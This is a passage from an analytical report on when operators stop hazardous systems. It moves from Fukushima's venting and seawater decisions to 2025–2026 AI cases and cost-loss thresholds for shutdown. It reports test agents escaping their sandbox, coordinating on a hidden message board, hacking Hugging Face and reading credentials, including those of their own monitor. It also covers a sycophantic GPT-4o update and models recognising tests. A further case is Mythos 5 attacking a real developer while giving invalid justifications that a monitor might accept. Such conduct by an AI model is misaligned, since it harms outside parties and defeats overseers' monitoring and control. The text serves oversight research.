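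Unit 2 is a useful comparison because permission was plainly not the problem there. The government's approval at 1:30 a.m. on 12 March covered both reactors, but Unit 2's cooling system was still running. Yoshida ordered preparations at 5:30 that afternoon, before the pressure was high enough to vent, and by 11 a.m. on the 13th staff had opened a route as far as the bursting disk. The next day an explosion at Unit 3 knocked out the circuit that held one of the valves open. By the time the containment passed its pressure limit, late on the 14th, TEPCO had had permission for almost three days. Staff tried two routes that night. The pressure on one was too low to burst the disk, and the valve on the other closed within minutes. Venting never brought the pressure down.

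Much of this evidence comes from TEPCO, which had an interest in portraying its staff as willing. The IAEA's chronology relies on the plant's recorders and operators' logs, so it is only partly independent confirmation of TEPCO's account. Some details are more convincing because they embarrass the company, such as the dose above the limit and the late search for a compressor.

Stronger evidence of reluctance comes from three years earlier, in 2008, when a calculation made for TEPCO showed that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could hit the plant, which stood 10 metres above the sea. The engineers responsible wanted stronger defences. Yoshida, then a manager at headquarters, did not favour building for a wave that high, and his superior Sakae Muto asked a professional society to study the question while the design stayed as it was. Okuyama, drawing on court records in *TEPCO and its governance*,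 writes that one group manager saw this as "buying time". Defences begun in 2008 might not have been ready by 2011. But if they had kept the water out, staff could have opened the vent valves from the control room.

### Where the inquiries disagree

One disagreement concerns the evening of 11 March. Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, which cools steam from the reactor and returns it as water. At 6:18 p.m. operators opened its valves and saw steam, a sign that it was working. The steam soon stopped, and at 6:25 they closed one of the valves again. The emergency centre heard about the steam but not about the closure. At 9:19 p.m. a gauge seemed to show that water still covered the fuel, so the centre kept believing that the condenser was working.

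A think tank set up an independent commission, which reported in 2012, and a second one reviewed the lessons of the accident about a decade later. The second commission's report, Asia Pacific Initiative's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, says the first could not interview TEPCO's staff, including Yoshida, which must have limited what it could establish about the control room. A later chapter describes how poor sharing of information, including about the condenser, delayed the response. TEPCO considers it unlikely that the mistake delayed venting, because staff were already preparing to vent.

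TEPCO's defence is only partly convincing. People could still work in the reactor building that evening. An operator went in at 8:07 p.m. to read a pressure gauge, and a team spent about two hours opening five other valves by hand without unusual exposure. At 9:51 operators turned back after a dosimeter rose by 0.8 millisieverts in ten seconds, a rate that would reach the emergency limit in about 20 minutes. If the emergency centre had known that the reactor had no cooling, it could have sent a team to the vent valves while they were within reach. Opening them early would not necessarily have released anything, since the disk would have held the gas back until the pressure rose. But opening them that early would have taken unusual foresight, because nobody could yet read the containment pressure.

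The inquiries also describe TEPCO's relationship with authority differently. NAIIC, the commission appointed by Japan's parliament, called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" and, as Okuyama recounts, accused TEPCO's managers of passing responsibility to government agencies. In that light, asking the prime minister for permission to vent looks like an old habit. The government's own investigation committee made nearly the opposite complaint, that staff had taken important steps without seeking direction from their superiors. Both could be true, since headquarters may have deferred too much to ministers while the control rooms told headquarters too little.

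Another dispute concerns Prime Minister Naoto Kan's visit to the plant. The Cabinet Secretariat's *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*, a chapter of the government committee's final report, gives his reasons for going. At about 2 a.m. he concluded that his office was having to make decisions without understanding conditions at the plant, and that he should speak to Yoshida in person. His chief cabinet secretary warned that he might face political criticism for the visit.

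TEPCO says Kan's visit "did not directly delay" venting because preparations continued. This claim is more believable because the company could have deflected some criticism by blaming him. But Yoshida had to stop and brief Kan, and he gave the instruction to start venting at 9 a.m. one minute before Kan left. The records don't show whether the visit delayed that instruction or prompted it. When the Diet commission reported in July 2012, Kan agreed that the accident was man-made but said he had a different interpretation of his office's response, according to *TEPCO, NISA's dilly-dallying caused 'man-made disaster'*.

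The accounts also differ slightly on the evacuation, with TEPCO presenting the check on Okuma as consideration for residents and the IAEA listing it as a precondition agreed with Fukushima Prefecture. Residents within three kilometres had left by 12:30 a.m., but after the leak the government extended the evacuation to ten kilometres. The wait was easy to justify if people in Okuma were about to be exposed. It delayed the first team only a few minutes past the 9:00 target, though the real delay was longer if Yoshida chose that target to give residents time to leave.

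### Injecting seawater

Critics also suspected TEPCO of hesitating to use seawater, which can cool a reactor but may make it unusable afterwards, because it wanted to save a valuable asset. Fire engines began pumping fresh water into Unit 1 at about 4 a.m. on 12 March and pumped more regularly from 5:46. At around noon, while fresh water was still going in, Yoshida ordered preparations for seawater, and TEPCO's president approved. Staff recorded the end of the fresh water injection at 2:53 p.m., and Yoshida ordered the switch to seawater at 2:54.

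Yoshida's order to inject seawater took four hours and ten minutes to carry out. At 3:36 p.m., just before the new line was ready, an explosion wrecked the hoses and injured five people. Staff rescued the injured, checked radiation levels, cleared radioactive debris and gathered hoses from hydrants elsewhere on the site before seawater began to flow at 7:04 p.m. Yoshida might have started preparing earlier than noon, since he knew the tanks held a limited amount of water, but the explosion caused most of the delay after his order. By evening there was little left to save, because the fuel had been without proper cooling for a day and the building had lost its roof.

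TEPCO then received conflicting messages about whether the government had authorized the seawater injection. At 6:05 p.m. its headquarters and the plant learned that the industry minister had used his legal powers to order it. At about 7:25, some 20 minutes after pumping began, TEPCO's liaison at the prime minister's office called to say the office had not yet approved it. According to TEPCO, headquarters assumed that Kan and his advisers were still debating whether seawater was necessary, and felt unable to continue without his consent. The liaison expected only a short pause. After consulting the plant, headquarters decided to suspend the injection.

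Yoshida kept the seawater flowing. He judged that nothing mattered more for preventing further damage, and he was almost certainly right, since damaged fuel had already gone four hours without water. The officials had reason to be cautious, because there was some concern that the nuclear chain reaction might restart. Staff began adding boric acid, which suppresses the reaction, to the seawater at 8:45 p.m., but this did not require stopping the flow. Yoshida's decision still set a risky precedent, because another manager might be just as confident and wrong.

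The government committee counted the injection of seawater at Unit 1 among the few cases in which advice from the prime minister's office influenced what TEPCO did. This seems to conflict with Yoshida's refusal to stop the injection, but the advice probably changed the decision at headquarters without affecting the pumping. The committee found that in most other cases Yoshida had already reached much the same conclusion before the office's advice arrived.

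### Willing people without clear authority

Headquarters hesitated over the seawater injection because it was unsure who could approve it and what the prime minister had decided. Nobody in the dispute wanted the reactor to go without cooling. TEPCO had planned to report to the nuclear regulator in an emergency, not to the prime minister. The executives it sent to his office expected to explain the situation and leave, but they became the main link between the government and the plant, relying at first on mobile phones. The ministers they were advising learned of the explosion at Unit 1 from television.

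The same uncertainty slowed a much simpler step on the first afternoon, declaring a nuclear emergency. TEPCO reported at 4:45 p.m. that it might be unable to get water into two reactors. The industry minister agreed at about 5:35 that this required a declaration. Kan then asked about the reactors and the law, and the officials could not give definite answers, partly because they had not brought the relevant legal documents. He left for a meeting with other party leaders and gave his approval by about 6:30. The government issued the declaration at 7:03, two hours and 18 minutes after TEPCO's report, although no one is recorded as opposing it.

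The committee's account of the night of 14 March, published by Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, describes a more serious misunderstanding. TEPCO's president, Masataka Shimizu, telephoned ministers to say that the company might have to evacuate the plant if Unit 2 got worse. He did not make clear that the people needed to control the reactors would stay. The ministers thought he meant to abandon the plant, and they debated how to respond until about 3 a.m. without clearly understanding what staff were doing to get water into the reactor. Kan summoned Shimizu and asked him at about 4 a.m. whether he intended to withdraw. Shimizu said that was not what the company was thinking. Kan proposed a joint headquarters inside TEPCO's offices, and Shimizu accepted.

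## Decisions to stop AI systems in 2025 and 2026

Physical obstacles caused most of the venting delay at Fukushima. Stopping an AI system rarely involves such obstacles, so most of the delay comes earlier, while people work out what a warning means and whether it justifies stopping. The warning may be a sign that the system is acting against the intentions of the people responsible for it, or outside the limits they have set. They must also consider what they and others would lose if the system stopped, including services, revenue, research time and position against competitors.

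Few decisions of this kind are public, and most of the evidence about them comes from the companies involved.

### The alert of 27 June 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks without supervision, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. Some of the usual safeguards were off so that the test would measure the models' full ability. Over several weeks, agents escaped the test environment, exchanged messages without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

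OpenAI published a technical report on the incident that August. The table sets out what its staff knew at each point.

| Date | What staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team had seen an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have | Kept the models running; the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board |
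| 27 June | A security alert led responders to ExploitGym agents that were exchanging messages and moving through the network | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
| 4 and 5 July | Heavy agent activity had knocked out a shared software service, and someone had gained administrator control of it | Took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
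| 7 July | The known security holes were closed | Resumed the tests |
| 11 to 13 July | Nothing about the intrusion at Hugging Face, which was under way | Let the tests continue |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 UTC showed unusual activity in the research systems | Began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
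| 20 July | Stolen credentials linked the agents to the break-in | Told Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |

The responders on 27 June had a weaker warning than the table might suggest. Agents had gained administrator control of the shared service the evening before, but staff did not discover this until 5 July. In June, staff could see that agents were breaking the rules of a test, but they could not know that the agents would attack another company two weeks later. Anyone who knows about the attack will find it hard to judge the earlier signs fairly, as Fischhoff's experiments showed.

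Even so, the advice is hard to defend, because pausing one test would have cost little. Suppose a two-day pause cost $100,000 and a break-in at another company would cost $20 million. The action threshold would then be a 0.5% chance of a break-in, so the responders should have paused the test even if they thought a break-in was very unlikely. The real figures are unknown, but OpenAI interrupted its cybersecurity tests in early July to repair the shared service, so a short pause was clearly practical.

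It might also have been reasonable to let the run continue while somebody investigated, but OpenAI describes no further investigation between the advice of 27 June and the outage a week later. Its statement that stopping was not "required" suggests that the burden of proof was on anyone who wanted to stop the test, as it was on the engineers who worried about Columbia's foam.

The responders may also have seen so much cheating that this case didn't alarm them. OpenAI says that agents finding unintended ways to score well is a common problem, and that it has fixed most of the cases it has observed. If staff had come to expect such behaviour, this was an example of the normalization of deviance. The report doesn't include the number of similar alerts they had handled or how many had turned out to be harmless.

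### Repairing the service and restarting the test

OpenAI acted quickly once the shared service failed. It opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July and had a rebuilt service online by 01:16 the next morning. Tests resumed on the 7th, but by 00:06 on the 8th the repair had failed and agents had reached the internet again.

The leaders handling the incident did not know that agents had been cooperating through a message board, or why that mattered. The team from late May and the on-call staff from June each knew part of what had happened. The rebuild also happened to erase the messages (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026), so the problem with the board could easily have seemed to be over.

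Staff were also asking the wrong question. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first understood the break-in "primarily as a security issue". If staff saw the July outage the same way, they would naturally have asked whether the service was safe to use again, and after the repair it seemed to be. But the models had not changed. They still kept working on tasks that might be impossible and looked for ways around their limits when they got stuck. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Someone who knew this on 7 July would have had good reason to doubt that fixing a few security holes was enough.

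### The hours before the stop on 19 July

Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not learn of its agents' part in the break-in until a week after it happened. An alert about a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems led to the discovery. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes later.

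That delay could not affect the intrusion at Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier, but it mattered inside OpenAI. At 14:43, less than three hours after the alert, agents were reading secrets such as access credentials from a company data store. They read 956 secrets in all, including some belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Pausing the test during the investigation might have prevented this, but responders first had to connect the alert to ExploitGym, and OpenAI doesn't say when they did.

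The timing may have slowed the responders, because it was 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The alert of 27 June had come on a Saturday, and the outage had come at the start of the Fourth of July weekend. OpenAI does not say where its responders were or how they spent the five and a half hours, so nobody outside the company can tell how long they took to interpret the warning, decide what to do and carry it out.

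Stopping one test was also much quicker than stopping every copy of the model behind most of the intrusion. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of models by 23 July, but then found another copy and shut it down on 29 July.

### Misreading or fear of the cost

OpenAI does not say that it let the test run on 27 June, or resumed it on 7 July, to avoid losses from a pause. It says people misread a warning or knew only some of the facts, which is plausible because a pause would have caused little loss.

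OpenAI's silence about cost is weaker evidence than it seems, because the company had legal reasons to be careful. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI earlier in the week the article came out, and that other states had asked it to preserve documents. A company facing those demands would probably not volunteer that it had kept a test running to save time. OpenAI's two accounts of the missed signs, published on the same day, also differ slightly. In the technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while in the blog post it uses "should" instead of "could".

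OpenAI's later actions are better evidence. It paused some training of its most advanced models for two weeks and held back its largest training run for longer, which it said came "at significant cost". It restarted that run on 28 August. Because OpenAI accepted a much larger cost once the evidence was clear, the cost of pausing one test seems unlikely to have deterred it in June. By August, however, it was also under public and legal pressure to be cautious.

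OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because the company improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident. An earlier alert also might not have been enough, since staff received one on 27 June and let the test continue.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Two weeks before that alert, the US government had forced a much larger stop at another company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days before the stop, according to Asia Times. Anyone could use Fable 5, but only selected partners could use Mythos 5, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

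At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive citing national security. It barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic nevertheless disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied, presumably because it had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide to the order from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need controls for checking users' nationality.

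Anthropic announced the suspension less than seven hours after receiving the directive. The models remained unavailable to customers until the government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days later.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the only detailed account of the evidence. The government did not explain its concern in detail in its letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak (a way of getting around the model's safeguards) that could make Fable 5 help find flaws in software. The company reviewed a demonstration that turned up a few minor, already known flaws, and found that other public models could discover the same flaws without a jailbreak.

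If Anthropic was right, the suspension prevented very little harm. Suppose attackers could cause damage of 100 with Fable 5 and 95 with other models. Disabling Fable 5 then prevents damage of only 5. If the suspension costs 10, it is not worthwhile even if an attack is certain.

Anthropic also objected that the same standard, applied to every company, would halt almost all new releases, because it believes every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses of this kind. A warning that applies to every model can't help officials identify the dangerous ones. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to do so through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

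Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this view, and officials may have had information they did not share. They might also have feared that a narrow jailbreak was the first sign of a broader one. Before the launch, internal and outside testers spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards without finding a method that worked across many kinds of request, but Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would. A suspension is also easier to reverse than an attack, which is a reason to act first and check afterwards. That reason weakens the longer the suspension lasts, unless officials are learning something in the meantime.

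Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and it apologised to customers for the disruption. The software developer Simon Willison began his blog post about the news with "Well this is nuts" (Willison (2026)). But all of Anthropic's other models stayed available, and few businesses could have come to depend on Fable 5 within three days of its release. The same order a year later would probably have done far more harm.

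Officials were worried that people would misuse the models, not that the models would misbehave. Their evidence was about what a person could get Fable 5 to do, whereas OpenAI's staff had to interpret agents that were breaking limits without anyone telling them to. The case shows that a government can stop a widely used AI system within hours on disputed evidence, but it does not show how a government would respond to signs that the system itself was out of control.

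### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, despite some testers' unease, and withdrew it the same month. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and could encourage their doubts, anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI's guidelines for its models discourage sycophancy, so this was a mild form of AI misbehaviour. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that the model had supported users' delusions and destructive ideas.

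OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that most of the evidence before the update's release was favourable. The model generally did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update because users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

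OpenAI could learn little about this problem from the trial with users, because people tend to like flattery. Suppose staff thought there was a 10% chance that the update was too flattering. Suppose also that users would approve of a flattering model 90% of the time and a sound one 70% of the time. The users' approval should then have raised the staff's estimate slightly, to 12.5%. OpenAI instead treated it as a reason to discount the testers' unease.

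Delaying the GPT-4o update by a few days would have been valuable. Nobody was in danger without it, so the delay would only have postponed some improvements, such as more recent information. Staff could have used the time to ask the testers what felt wrong and check the model's answers for it. People at OpenAI had already been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

### Four days to withdraw it

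OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored its use for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

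The changed instructions were a partial measure that staff could apply within hours. The full withdrawal was also easy to accept because people could keep using ChatGPT with the earlier version. The shutdown therefore caused little disruption despite the number of users.

OpenAI released a model despite doubts about it and then quickly withdrew it, the opposite of what omission bias might suggest. The company describes the decision before the release as whether to "withhold" the update despite good results. If staff saw the release as the normal next step, holding it back was the choice they had to justify, and a vague feeling did not seem enough. By Sunday they had much clearer evidence and an earlier version to return to.

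This is the company's account of its own decision. It is more believable because the company admits a mistake, but it leaves out how many testers had doubts and how strongly they argued for a delay.

### Clarity, cost and who paid

The table compares the main decisions, including OpenAI's later pause in training.

| Decision | Evidence at the time | Cost of stopping | Who would bear that cost | Result |
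|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Good test results, but some uneasy testers | Low | Mainly OpenAI | Released |
| Withdrawal of GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Clear | Low, because the earlier version was available | Mainly OpenAI | Began four days after the release started |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June 2026 | Disputed | High | Anthropic and its customers | Stopped the same day |
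| ExploitGym, 27 June 2026 | Clear that agents were breaking limits, but unclear how serious this was | Low | OpenAI | Continued |
| ExploitGym, 19 July 2026 | Unclear at first, then clear | Low | OpenAI | Stopping began after five and a half hours |
| OpenAI's training pause, summer 2026 | Clear | High | OpenAI | Paused for two weeks, and longer for the largest run |

OpenAI's decisions followed the clarity of the evidence more closely than how much it stood to lose by stopping. It passed up two chances to stop when it had little to lose, before the GPT-4o release and on 27 June, and later accepted a pause when it had much more to lose. If potential losses were the main cause of delay, OpenAI should have stopped sooner when it had less to lose. But six decisions are too few to establish a pattern, and the public knows about them partly because something went visibly wrong or a government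 intervened. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing, so other companies have probably faced similar choices.

The Fable 5 suspension does not fit this pattern of delay, since it was expensive and based on disputed evidence. Anthropic lost business and its customers lost the service, but the officials who ordered the suspension bore none of these losses. They could expect severe blame if they ignored a warning and an attack followed. These incentives favour stopping a system quickly, whether or not the evidence justifies it.

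OpenAI, by contrast, had an incentive to continue, because it would have borne the small burden of pausing ExploitGym, while much of the harm from continuing fell on Hugging Face. California is now trying to make OpenAI bear more of that harm. In November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company, alleging that it knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards. He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he considers risky, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified.

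None of these decisions was a strong test of whether companies delay a shutdown because they fear its cost. A strong test would require an ambiguous warning of AI misbehaviour in a product that earns much of a company's revenue and has no earlier version to fall back on.

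## Uncertain evidence of AI misbehaviour against certain shutdown costs

The cost-loss rule can show what a company should do when an AI system suspected of misbehaviour earns most of its revenue. It can also show where careful people would still disagree. The worked examples use invented figures.

### One warning and two costs

Suppose staff think there is a 1% chance that an AI system is seriously misbehaving. A monitor then flags the system for copying files it had no reason to touch. Staff judge that a misbehaving system is five times as likely to do this as a sound one. The odds of misbehaviour rise from 1 to 99 to 5 to 99, a probability of about 4.8%, so a harmless explanation is still about 20 times as likely.

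If the system is misbehaving and nobody stops it, the loss will be 1,000. Whether to act depends on how much has to stop. If pausing one task for a few days would avert the loss and costs 2, the action threshold is 0.2%, and staff should pause it. If only a general shutdown would avert the loss, at a cost of 100, the threshold is 10%, and staff should keep the system running and look for better evidence.

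The case for the pause hardly depends on the 1% that staff started with, but the case for the shutdown does.

| Chance of misbehaviour before the warning | Chance after it | Pause costing 2 | General shutdown costing 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | Worthwhile | Not worthwhile |
| 1% | 4.8% | Worthwhile | Not worthwhile |
| 3% | 13% | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| 10% | 36% | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |

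Two engineers who initially put the chance of misbehaviour at 1% and 3% will disagree about the shutdown after reading the same alert, and there is no long record of similar systems to show whose estimate is right. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise the more sceptical engineer's estimate to about 20%, and both would then favour shutting down.

On these figures, the pause is worthwhile even at 1%, before any warning. Companies already do something similar when they hold models back for testing before release. But a pause averts the loss only if staff use it to find the fault. A company that paused after every alert without investigating would lose 2 each time without averting the loss.

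### Growing dependence

The shutdown cost rises as people come to rely on a system and lose the means to work without it. In the table, the possible loss stays at 1,000 and the starting probability stays at 1%. The last column gives the strength of evidence that would justify a general shutdown.

| How much people depend on the system | Shutdown cost | Action threshold | How many times likelier the evidence must be if the system is misbehaving |
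|---|---|---|---|
| It is new, and the earlier version still works | 20 | 2% | 2 |
| It is widely used, but rival systems could replace it | 100 | 10% | 11 |
| Hospitals and banks use it daily, and few staff remember the old methods | 300 | 30% | 42 |
| It runs services that nobody can operate by hand | 600 | 60% | 149 |

The strength of evidence needed to justify a shutdown grows faster than the cost of shutting down. From the second row of the table to the last, the cost rises sixfold, while the required strength of evidence rises more than thirteenfold. A warning that would easily have justified withdrawing a system in its first month may be far too weak five years later.

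However, the possible loss may also grow. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, expect that economic and strategic pressure will lead to AI doing higher-stakes work with wider permissions. A system with wider permissions can do more damage. If the loss and the shutdown cost both triple, the threshold stays the same. The threshold probably rises most for systems that do a lot of routine work with few permissions, such as bookkeeping for thousands of firms, and less for a system that controls a power grid.

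### Tests that a model can recognise

Hurricane forecasts improve as the storm approaches, which is much of the reason to wait for the next forecast. Testing an AI system gives a better estimate of how likely it is to misbehave only if it behaves in the test as it would in ordinary use, and models often recognise that they are being tested.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has measured this in several ways. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models simulated jobs as research assistants inside an AI company, with chances to sabotage safety research. They found no sabotage. But Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases, and in 36.3% when it reasoned before answering. The figures for an early version of Opus 4.5 were 12.7% and 17.1%. The researchers acknowledge that their tests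 could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident of escaping detection.

More recent models notice tests more often. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The Sonnet 4.5 figure comes from a different test, so the rise between the two does not measure the trend exactly. In Anthropic's own audits, investigators linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The forum writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little idea of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. A decision-maker would need to know the size of that effect, because a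 model can notice a test and still behave as it would anywhere else.

Suppose a sound system always passes a certain test, and a misbehaving one passes 40% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test. A pass then lowers the estimated probability of misbehaviour from 4.8% to 2.0%. If the misbehaving system recognises nine tests in ten and always passes those, a pass lowers the estimate only to 4.5%. In that case, a week of testing has almost no value, and the system may be doing harm in the meantime.

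Bad behaviour in a test is also hard to interpret, because the model may have thought that nothing in the test was real. In July 2026, during an AISI hacking test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into the software of a real developer who had nothing to do with the test, and stated in its reasoning that the people it was targeting were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. This seems right, since Mythos 5 made that claim about real people.

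The investigators then tested other models in a simulated copy of the incident. They excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from these tests because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 behaved better than the company's earlier models, but the investigators think this may be partly because it suspected that its alignment was being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or test awareness explains the improvement in newer models. The two organisations had shared their findings and worked from the same transcripts, so more data of the same kind may not resolve the disagreement.

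### Finding evidence afterwards

Waiting sometimes makes the evidence clearer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude models had broken into outside systems. In August, the company found a fourth case in transcripts the first search had missed, about seven months after it occurred in January. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

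Writing for the evaluation organisation METR, Rein (2026) judges in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that current systems are still relatively bad at hiding what they do. He links to an OpenAI case in which monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. Staff stopped the run 2.5 hours later. Concealment can't explain this delay, because most of it came after a person had started reviewing the evidence.

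This advantage may not last. In May 2026, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight could degrade. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening, some faster than they had expected. If that continues, a company that delays a decision in order to gather more evidence may get less evidence from its next model.

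### When the system explains itself

A sudden jump in a dam's gauge comes with no explanation, but an AI agent usually writes out its reasoning as it works. Companies use other AI models to check that text for signs of trouble. If the text includes a plausible excuse, the monitoring model reads the excuse along with the evidence.

Järviniemi and his colleagues tested how Mythos 5 arrived at its excuse. Long tasks overflow a model's working memory, so the software periodically replaces the record of the task with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the developer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue while another program simulated the results of its actions. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would do harm.

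After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the investigators also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models, out of seven tested, also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would do harm. This result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the investigators asked only whether the developer was real, the gap between answers and behaviour was clear in three models.

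Someone who questioned Mythos 5 before deciding whether to stop it would therefore have heard sensible answers that did little to predict its behaviour. Its stated reasons were also unreliable. It often inferred that the developer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, but a human using one would have the same file. The investigators listed 15 types of clearly invalid justification, all supporting the conclusion that the developer was simulated. Anthropic had drawn a similar lesson from one of its own incidents, in which its monitor would probably have accepted the model's reasoning.

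None of this shows that the model was trying to deceive anyone. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of attacks included any explicit reasoning about real harm, which looks more like carelessness than a plan. People also explain away warnings about their own work, as Boeing's optimistic repair dates suggest. In both cases, an explanation that a sound system and a misbehaving one would both give should leave the estimate at 4.8%, and staff have to check it against records that the system did not write.

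### Competitors that keep going

A developer that stops its own AI system may lose customers to a rival, whereas a regulator's order to ground an aircraft model applies to every airline in the country.

Suppose the public loses only 2 from a pause, because people can switch to another company's system, while the developer loses 20 in business. Misbehaviour would cause a loss of 1,000, of which the developer would bear 200 and outsiders the rest. Pausing is then worthwhile for the public if the probability of misbehaviour is above 0.2%, but for the developer only if it is above 10%. At a probability of 4.8%, the developer would keep the system running even without omission bias or a misreading of the evidence.

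Developers can also argue that stopping achieves little if a rival's system has the same fault. This argument has merit, but it matters more for a general shutdown than for a pause. If half the dangerous work would move to a rival, stopping averts a loss of 500 instead of 1,000. The threshold for the pause rises to 0.4%, still far below 4.8%. The threshold for the general shutdown rises from 10% to 20%, so someone whose estimate was 15% would no longer choose it.

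There is little direct evidence that competition has made an AI company delay a shutdown or pause. No company has publicly given fear of rivals as its reason for ignoring a warning, though a company would be unlikely to admit this. OpenAI's training pause in the summer of 2026 shows that a leading developer will sometimes accept a competitive loss, at least when the evidence is clear and public.

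### Losses that cannot be repaired

Stix and colleagues grade the loss of control over AI by how many people it harms, how badly, and how hard it is to interrupt. The lowest level consists of deviations, which do some harm but are fairly easy to contain. The next level consists of events that do great damage and are difficult to contain, perhaps at great cost. The highest level is permanent, and the example they give is human extinction.

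Every flood does some permanent harm, but survivors can rebuild and officials can learn to act sooner next time. Nobody could do either after extinction, so even a small chance of it can outweigh the other losses in the calculation. Suppose a permanent disaster counts as a loss of 1,000,000, and one in 100 cases of serious misbehaviour would lead to it. The average loss from misbehaviour then rises from 1,000 to about 11,000, and the threshold for the general shutdown falls from 10% to 0.9%, so the 4.8% warning justifies a shutdown. If only one case in 10,000 would lead to a permanent disaster, the threshold is 9.1% and the same warning is too weak to justify a shutdown.

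The decision changes at about one in 900. Nobody can tell whether the true figure is one in 500 or one in 5,000, and the value of 1,000,000 is just as arbitrary. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that even a 5% probability of the worst case should compel decision-makers to treat the danger as a national priority. That is easy to accept, but making something a priority is much less disruptive than switching off the systems a country depends on. The 5% is also the probability of the worst case, whereas the 4.8% in the example is only the probability that one system is misbehaving.

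Permanence gives the clearest reason to act before the evidence is good, but the answer again depends on who sets the worst case.

### Catching an AI in an escape attempt

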